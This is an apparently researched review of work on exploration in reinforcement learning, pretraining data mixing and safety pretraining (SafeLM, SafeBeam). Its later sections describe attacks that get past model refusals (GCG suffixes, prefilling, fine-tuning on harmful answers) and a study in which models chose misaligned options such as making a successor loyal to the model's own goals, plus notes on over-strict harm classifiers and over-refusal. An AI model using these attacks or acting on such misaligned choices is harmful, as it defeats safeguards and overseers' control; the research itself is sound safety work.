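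EDE's network has M output heads on top of shared layers. Each head predicts N quantiles of the future reward, which describe its whole distribution as well as its average. If θ_ij is head i's prediction for quantile j, θ̄_j is the average of that quantile across heads, and Q is the average of everything, the two uncertainties are

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j}\sum_{i}(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j)^2, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{ale}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j(\bar\theta_j - Q)^2$$

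Suppose there are two heads with two quantiles each. If both heads predict 0 and 10, their predictions match but the predicted outcome is random, so the epistemic term is 0 and the aleatoric term is 25. If one head predicts 2 and 2 while the other predicts 8 and 8, the epistemic term is 9 and the aleatoric term is 0. The expected reward is 5 in both cases, but only the disagreement between heads is a reason to explore. The agent takes the action with the highest Q + φσ_epi. Several copies of the agent play in parallel with different values of φ, so some keep exploring after others have settled on a good policy.

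The main test was Procgen, a set of Atari-like games with algorithmically generated levels. After 25 million training steps, EDE's median score across the games was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, was more than twice QR-DQN's. Its mean score was about the same as that of IDAAC, the strongest earlier method. Exploring by total uncertainty gave significantly worse test scores than exploring by epistemic uncertainty alone, which supports separating epistemic uncertainty from the total.

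The team changed only the exploration rule of an existing algorithm, Rainbow, and raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7% on Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. The paper's claim to the state of the art is slightly overstated, since a specialized network with about a hundred times as many parameters scored 12.1%, though the margins of error overlap.

Better exploration can raise test scores by helping the agent master its training levels sooner or by teaching it things that those levels do not require. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and the Procgen scores do not distinguish between them. The grid experiment does, but the team designed it to show the effect. EDE also takes more compute to run because it uses an ensemble.

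### Adjusting the pretraining mixture during training

Engineers choose the data for pretraining a language model. The data typically comes from several domains, such as web pages, code and scientific papers, and they must decide how often to sample each. One common approach first tunes the mixture on small "proxy" models. For DoReMi, a well-known example, a single round of proxy training takes an estimated 760 GPU-hours, and the resulting mixture may not suit a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) or a larger model.

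In *Adaptive Data Optimization*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) first tested whether choosing the order of training examples could improve training. They optimized the order of a fixed training set for a logistic regression and for a small neural network, then trained newly initialized models in that order. Over 50 repetitions, these models did much better on average than models trained in a random order. But finding the optimized order took far more computation than it saved, so they wanted a substitute that needed little computation and worked within a single training run.

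Their method, Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), starts by fitting a scaling law to the training loss of each domain k:

$$\hat L_k(n) = \varepsilon_k + \beta_k n^{-\alpha_k}$$

Here n is the amount of data the model has seen. The constant ε_k is the loss that no amount of further training would remove; it is high for varied web text and low for predictable text such as code. The exponent α_k reflects how quickly the rest of the loss falls, and β_k sets its scale. ADO refits these curves throughout training, so each needs to be accurate only for a short stretch ahead. The slope of the curve then gives the expected fall in loss from one more example:

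$$-\frac{d\hat L_k}{dn} = \frac{1}{n}\,\alpha_k\,\big(\hat L_k(n)-\varepsilon_k\big)$$

The term in brackets is the reducible loss, the part that training can still remove. Suppose that, at equal token counts, code has an exponent of 0.3 and a reducible loss of 0.5, while web text has an exponent of 0.1 and a reducible loss of 1.0. The code loss is falling at 0.15/n and the web loss at 0.10/n, so the next batch should contain more code, even though web text has the larger reducible loss.

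A domain's loss can also fall because of what the model learned elsewhere. ADO therefore gives a domain more credit if the model has recently trained on it. It keeps a running average h_k of the domain's share π_k of recent batches, and multiplies the learning speed by a power of that average and by a prior weight μ_k, usually the domain's share of all tokens:

$$h_k(t) = 0.1\,\pi_k(t) + 0.9\,h_k(t-1)$$
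$$\rho_k(t) \propto \mu_k\; h_k(t)^{0.5}\;\frac{1}{n}\,\alpha_k\,\big(\hat L_k(n)-\varepsilon_k\big)$$

Each domain's final sampling share combines 10% of its current preference ρ_k with 90% of that preference's average over the whole run, and no share falls below about 1%. If code and web text had equal priors and equal recent shares, their preferences would be 60% and 40%. With both averages at 50%, the next batch would be 51% code, so the mixture changes slowly.

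The team trained models with 124 million parameters on about 15 billion tokens and models with 1.3 billion parameters on about 125 billion tokens. The data came from the Pile, a public collection of text. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on seven benchmarks that mostly test common-sense reasoning.

| Mixture | 124M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original Pile weights | 45.4 | – |
| DoReMi | 45.5 | 57.5 |
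| Online Data Mixing (adapts during training, favours domains with high loss) | 46.1 | – |
| Balanced (every domain equal) | 45.7 | 55.7 |
| Natural (each domain's share of tokens) | 46.3 | 58.5 |
| ADO | 47.0 | 59.0 |

ADO added 20 minutes to a training run of three and a half days, or about 0.4%. The strongest competitor was "Natural", a method that only requires counting tokens and that few earlier studies had tried. ADO's gains over Natural were modest, at 0.7 and 0.5 points. ADO was slightly worse than Natural at predicting held-out text from the Pile, but better on SlimPajama and FineWeb, which are more heavily filtered.

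Böther, Yao and colleagues at ETH Zurich found larger gains when they independently reimplemented ADO for *Mixtera* (2025) and trained models with 1.6 and 3.6 billion parameters. Averaged over seven benchmarks, ADO beat the natural mixture by about 2.2 points at both sizes. But at the larger size it did worse on SlimPajama text, on which Jiang's team had seen an improvement with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Böther and colleagues could not find out why their results differed from the originals, even after corresponding with Jiang's team, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

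Comparisons of other mixing methods give reason for caution. In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) compared nine existing mixtures at six compute budgets. UniMax, a simple rule that spreads training as evenly as possible over the datasets and limits how often each one repeats, performed best. It beat DoReMi and Online Data Mixing, but ADO was not in the comparison. *DataFlex* (2026) reports that DoReMi and Online Data Mixing, both learned methods, beat natural proportions on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 0.45 and 0.79 points for a 3-billion-parameter model. This is weak evidence because the baseline scored 25.17%, about the same as guessing among four options.

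A survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, places ADO among the methods that need the least computation, but notes that this efficiency comes with limited modelling capacity. ADO, for instance, models each domain's effect on itself and ignores most of its effect on the others. The survey also finds that mixtures learned in one setting often fail in another. ADO partly avoids this problem by learning a new mixture in every run. According to *Olmix* (2026), most mixing methods also assume a fixed list of domains, although developers in real projects keep adding, removing and revising datasets.

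### Teaching a language model to gather information

Once trained, a language model may itself have to decide what to find out, for example by asking a customer questions before suggesting a repair. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, tried to teach this as a general skill. They built ten groups of text-based tasks in which the model must uncover hidden information over several turns:

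- guessing games: twenty questions, guess my city, Wordle and Mastermind
- searches on a grid: Battleship and Minesweeper
- conversations: customer service and murder mystery
- inferring the rule behind a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes step by step
- a bandit problem, in which the model has 20 tries to find which of several options pays best on average

Their method, PAPRIKA, trains the model on its own attempts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, made 20 varied attempts at most tasks. The team paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse one. They first trained the model to imitate about 17,000 successful attempts, then used about 5,300 pairs for preference training, which raises the probability of the better attempt relative to the worse one. The loss included only the model's own turns, since the model does not control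 the replies it receives.

Training on all ten groups raised the average success rate by 47% of its original value, and scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. To test transfer, the team left out one group at a time and tested the model on it. Success on the bandit problem rose from 42.25% to 62.25% after training on only the other nine groups, but that figure comes from a single test problem. Results also improved on the other left-out groups that the team highlights, though only slightly on Mastermind, and Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that some new tasks might not benefit.

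Generating attempts takes more compute than updating weights in this kind of training, so the team also looked for a way to choose useful tasks. The model learns nothing from comparing attempts at a task if they all score the same. The team therefore measured a task's learning potential by the standard deviation of its scores divided by their mean, and used the UCB rule to choose between easy, medium and hard versions of twenty questions. After three rounds, this beat random selection by 1.4 points in average success, and by 3.3 points when the model had four tries. The method still needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, because it has no other source of good examples.

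### The argument of "The Era of Exploration"

That dependence on the starting model is central to the essay *The Era of Exploration* (Jiang, June 2025). Jiang argues that progress in AI will depend less on larger models and more on exploration, in the broad sense of deciding which data a learner sees.

Reinforcement learning makes good attempts more likely and bad ones less likely, so it has nothing to work with unless some attempts are good. Starting from nothing, these are very hard to find. Even in the simplest setting, where a table can list every state and action, the number of episodes an agent needs grows at least in proportion to

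$$\frac{S A H^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and ε the permitted shortfall from the best policy. For a language model, every possible beginning of a text is a state and every possible next token is an action, so learning from scratch would be practically impossible. Pretraining makes it feasible because the model comes to produce sensible continuations. Jiang calls the cost of pretraining an "exploration tax" paid in advance. On this view, small models improve when they learn from the written reasoning of larger ones because they inherit exploration that the larger model has already paid for.

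The essay divides additional computing power for exploration between two uses. "World sampling" means choosing which problems to learn from, which includes designing tasks for an agent and selecting documents for pretraining. ADO and Jiang's later work on rewriting and labelling harmful web text both fall under it. "Path sampling" means choosing what to try within a problem, as in EDE. Training on too few problems leads to overfitting, while exploring each problem too little means learning little from it. Jiang expects the best division of computing power between the two to follow a scaling law, like the known trade-off between model size and amount of data, but offers no measurements.

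The goal of path sampling is clear, to reduce the model's uncertainty, but the known methods require too much compute for large models. World sampling has no agreed goal, and Jiang suspects that people will have to design many environments by hand before anyone can automate the work. The essay cites the PAPRIKA results as preliminary evidence that fairly few environments are enough for general exploration, but the weak transfer to Mastermind doesn't support so strong a conclusion.

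The main evidence for path sampling comes from Procgen, where better exploration doubled test performance. Language models usually explore only by sampling their own answers with added randomness. Jiang acknowledges that few attempts to improve on this have succeeded, and says the problem may be too hard, the methods may need too many resources, or researchers may not have put in enough effort yet.

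### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond pretraining

Two months before the essay, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested how far reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities beyond those it gained in pretraining. They compared models before and after training on problems with automatically checkable answers, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With a high k, this measure includes problems that a model can solve but rarely does. For example, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

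The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Training had made some correct solutions more likely and others too rare to appear. The base model's correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses, since a manual check of 25 of the hardest school-level problems it solved found valid reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of them. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

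Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify one mechanism behind this limit. A common training method samples a group of attempts at each problem and scores each attempt against the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

The reward r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ and σ_r are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε here is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of one in a thousand, all eight attempts fail 99% of the time.

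To overcome this, Cai and colleagues looked for problems at the edge of a model's ability by sampling 256 attempts at each problem. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems before returning to reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 on competition mathematics by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

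Both studies support Jiang's account of pretraining as exploration done in advance. The 2026 gain also suggests that choosing problems carefully helps, although that gain relied on a teacher's solutions as well. Neither study tests the more ambitious idea that a model could find new solutions without outside help by exploring better within a problem. The limit may not be permanent, since Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what models could solve.

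## 2025–2026: Building safety into pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues rewrote and labelled harmful web pages before training a language model on them. Adaptive Data Optimization had changed only how often each kind of text appeared in training.

Raw web text includes hateful, fraudulent and dangerous material. Maini and colleagues argue that a model learns harmful behaviour from such text and that post-training only hides the behaviour: "alignment is not unlearning". Sachin Goyal made the same case that month in a talk at the Indian Institute of Science, and added that even harmless further training can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. KIAC's *Safety Pretraining* (2025) summarizes the talk.

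Pratyush Maini, Goyal and Dylan Sam share first authorship. Jiang is sixth of nine authors on the April 2025 preprint and sixth of ten on the NeurIPS 2025 version. The argument is the whole team's, and Jiang makes no separate statement in the paper about AI risk or governance.

### Turning harmful text into training material

The team first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score a sample of web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. They trained a lightweight classifier on about 10,000 of these examples and had Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model, score texts using the same instructions. Each text received the higher of the classifier's and Qwen's scores, because the team preferred flagging a harmless page to missing a harmful one. Some other models were far too strict. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation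 exposure".

The team used Llama 3.1-8B to rewrite texts with scores of 1 to 3. Given 12 prompts for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, the model produced about 100 billion tokens of text that explains why the subject is sensitive. In one example, it turned a web listing for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The rewrites were meant to keep the facts and add context, but the published excerpt of this one omits the date and the place.

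The team converted texts with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. They varied the speakers' names and occupations. They then had a model turn these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, so that the same principles also appeared outside conversation.

The last change was to add a warning tag, a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content". The team inserted it at a random 5% of positions in harmful text, which worked better than 3% or 10%, and never in safe text. A model trained this way learns to predict the tag when a text is turning harmful. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses those predictions while the model generates text.

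SafeBeam is a form of beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends them all at every step. For each extended answer y′, it computes

$$p_\tau(y') = f(\tau \mid y')$$

where f is the model's predicted probability for the next token and τ is the tag. It discards the half of the answers with the highest values, then keeps the most likely of the rest. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 20%, 9%, 3% and 1%, SafeBeam drops the first two however fluent they are. The cut is relative, so if all four lead somewhere harmful, two still survive.

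### Results at three stages

The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and released a family of them as SafeLM. Training covered 600 billion tokens, according to *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, the model card from locuslab, Kolter's research group. The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests a model complies with. A base model, which has only been pretrained, does not reliably follow instructions, so the team rewrote the requests as unfinished texts for it to complete.

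All models then went through the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusals. Finally, the team trained them on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Further training on harmless data like this, which a customer might also do, is called benign fine-tuning. The table shows ASR in percent.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
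|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| After post-training | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | 38.8 | 23.0 | 8.3 |

The middle row supports the claim that post-training can give a misleading picture of safety. All three models look safe at that stage, and a developer who stopped testing there would miss the difference that appears after a little mathematics training.

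The best-known figures all depend on SafeBeam. The NeurIPS abstract reports that safety pretraining cuts ASR from 38.8% to 8.4%, and the preprint's figures for base models are 44% and 11%. With ordinary decoding, ASR after fine-tuning is 23.0%, a reduction of about two fifths instead of four fifths. Anyone who runs the open weights can leave out SafeBeam, so 23.0% is the more relevant figure for an openly released model. Maini and colleagues understate the safety-pretrained models' increase after fine-tuning, from 0.7% to 23.0%, when they call it marginal.

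Attack success rate (ASR) measures how often a model helps people who ask for something harmful. It does not measure whether the model would pursue aims of its own, for example by deceiving its developers or resisting being shut down. A low ASR is therefore evidence that a model is harder to misuse, but it is little evidence about those other risks.

### What each ingredient contributes

The team also added the ingredients one at a time and measured ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

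| Pretraining data | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Safe text and rewritten text | 33.6 |
| The same with refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| The same with moral education | 23.0 (20.0 in the paper's prose) |
| The same with tags and SafeBeam | 8.3 |

In Maini and colleagues' results, rewriting lowered the attack success rate by 10.2 points, the refusal dialogues by 8.5, and moral education by 2.1 or 5.1, depending on which figure is right. They nevertheless credit moral education with the largest gain.

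Training on only the safest text raised ASR by 5 points, which is awkward for the paper's main argument. If models complied with harmful requests because they had absorbed harmful text, removing that text should have lowered ASR. Maini and colleagues reply that a model that has never seen unsafe material has not learned how to respond to it. That is plausible, but it attributes compliance to a gap in the model's training rather than to harmful text it absorbed.

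They also tested whether the tag has to be there from the start. After the mathematics training, the ASR was about 30% when the tag was added only in post-training, and about 8% when it was part of pretraining. Since 8% is also the figure for the full pipeline, some of this difference may come from the rewritten text and refusals.

General ability hardly changed. The average score over nine benchmarks was 42.8% with raw text and 42.9% with all the new data, although the score on GSM8K fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous). The introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but the section on a test with 300 such requests reports no apparent loss. All the experiments used one model size and one fine-tuning dataset, so it is unclear whether the benefit holds for larger models or other kinds of further training.

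### When to introduce the new data

Maini and colleagues compared their method to a childhood in which difficult subjects come up gradually and under supervision, but their models trained on the altered data from the first step. In a follow-up without Jiang, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when this data was introduced. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on text with a safety score of 0 and added the rewritten, refusal and tagged data after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens. They trained a fourth model only on safe text.

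With ordinary decoding, the safest base models were those that started getting the new data after 20% or 60% of training, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was better, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag means. A linear classifier could also separate safe from harmful text more cleanly using the internal activations of models that started early.

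The team also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that a model complies. With SafeBeam, models that started at 20% or 60% resisted the attack much better than the others, but timing made no noticeable difference with ordinary decoding.

Starting later also reduces the total amount of new data, so timing and quantity vary together. Sam and colleagues respond that safety did not simply rise or fall with quantity, which suggests that timing has its own effect. The spread they report for ordinary decoding seems to come from sampling each model's answers five times. It would not show how much a second pretraining run might differ, so small differences between the 0% and 20% starts deserve little weight.

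Using the new data from the beginning did not visibly harm the model's ability. Its average benchmark accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text. The difference was larger on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, at 12.7% against 6.0%, which fits the idea that rewriting preserves knowledge that filtering removes.

### Harmful answers from safe text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Beyond Safe Data* that filtering may fail because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. Nobody can trace exactly how this happens with real web text, so the Tsinghua University team built a world of invented medical facts in which compounds lead to good or bad outcomes.

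A text in this world may state that drug B leads to heart failure, which is an ordinary warning about a side effect. Content is harmful only when it goes from a bad outcome to a drug that would cause it, as when someone asks how to give another person heart failure. The team trained small models (135 million parameters) on several versions of the data and taught all of them to refuse such questions. They then attacked the models by writing the first words of their answers (prefilling) or by fine-tuning them on harmless data.

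| Pretraining data | ASR with prefilling (%) | ASR after benign fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0 | 62.0 |
| All mention of bad outcomes removed | near 0 | near 0 |
| Harmful statements removed, safety verdicts added | 7.6 | 2.2 |

The filtered models were trained without any harmful statements, yet attackers could often get harmful answers from them because the models had learned to reverse the safe facts. Removing every mention of a bad outcome from the training data prevented this, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of that drop probably comes from the experiment's design, since questions about side effects counted as harmless and the training data no longer covered side effects.

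Rewriting did worse than filtering here, the reverse of what Maini and colleagues found, but the rewriting methods differed a good deal. Li and colleagues filled in a template that calls the outcome dangerous and still links it to the drug, and they included no refusal dialogues in the pretraining data. Their result shows that adding a warning isn't enough when the dangerous fact stays in place. It doesn't directly test SafeLM's longer recipe.

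Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered data for a different purpose in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), whose subtitle describes it as a way to build "tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight LLMs". Li and colleagues group it with studies that try to suppress particular capabilities, such as those that could contribute to biological risks. Sam and colleagues treat it as equivalent to their own model trained only on safe text, but either approach can succeed where the other fails. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can't supply it even if it doesn't refuse the request, but one that has never seen a refusal may comply with any request it can fulfil.

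These results conflict less than they seem to. Removing harmful text in general did not make models refuse more reliably in either Carnegie Mellon study. Removing a specific body of knowledge might still work if the filter also catches the harmless-looking facts from which a model could infer it. Results from the artificial medical world suggest that this is hard to do and may also remove useful knowledge.

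### Stronger attacks on SafeLM

Li and colleagues also tested SafeLM and a conventionally trained model of the same size. Both refused almost all direct requests, but prefilling and GCG attacks succeeded at high rates against both. When the team fine-tuned the models on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, ASR rose above 75% for both, and SafeLM's ASR still exceeded 60% with SafeBeam. This fine-tuning is a much harsher test than fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and it removed whatever protection SafeLM had gained from pretraining.

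Li and colleagues attribute part of this to SafeLM's tags, which sit at random positions. A tag can therefore come before the harmful passage it is meant to mark, and the model is never trained to judge what it has just written. Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits each document into segments of about 100 words and adds a verdict after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. An end-of-text token follows every "Unsafe" verdict, so the model learns to stop there.

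They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on 100 billion tokens. ASR was near zero after fine-tuning on GSM8K and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. The model recognized 91.2% of unsafe responses when the verdicts were included in both pretraining and post-training, compared with 80.4% when they were included only in post-training.

The comparison favours the new method somewhat. The team mixed about 30 of each model's original post-training examples into the fine-tuning data, and for their own model they also added a token that prompts it to begin with a verdict. A company that controls fine-tuning and access to its model could do both, but someone who downloads the weights could skip them. Without these two measures, ASR rose to 20.8% after the mathematics training and 79.5% after training on harmful answers. None of the methods compared protects an open model against a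 determined user who retrains it. Li and colleagues report large reductions in their ICML 2026 abstract without mentioning the two measures, though they disclose them in the full paper.

### Text about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model predicts an AI system will act when the system's own interests seem to be at stake, which ASR does not measure. Web text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that lie or seize power. A model trained on them might behave the same way when told it is an AI assistant.

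The team trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first used ordinary data, and the second used data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary data plus an extra 1% of artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The team then tested the models on 4,174 multiple-choice questions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The questions fall into two groups, and the artificial documents covered situations only from the first. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the base models chose the misaligned option.

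| Pretraining data | Situations covered | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Filtering helped here, unlike in the Carnegie Mellon experiments, but adding good examples helped far more. The benefit carried over to situations the documents did not cover and lasted after the models received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

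The model that had read about badly behaved AI was also better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. Maini and colleagues give a similar explanation for the failure of safe-only data.

Picking an answer on a test is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and the artificial documents described the same kind of choice as the test questions. The held-out questions rule out simple memorization of answers, but they have the same format and general subject as the others. The study therefore shows that pretraining text shapes what a model expects of an AI assistant, but gives only indirect evidence about how the model would act with real tools and consequences.

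In this study, by contrast, adding the good examples only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model without repeating all of pretraining. General ability fell by at most 4 percentage points on average across seven benchmarks.

### Use by AI developers

Developers commonly filter out harmful or otherwise undesirable text before training. Li and colleagues cite reports from the teams behind Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as examples. Filtering is the simplest method in this line of research, and it did the least to improve refusals in the work at Carnegie Mellon.

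There is no evidence that developers rewrite or tag harmful text on a large scale. In June 2026, Li and colleagues described SafeLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters, as the only publicly available safety-pretrained model. Companies rarely publish all their pretraining data, so some may use such methods without reporting them.
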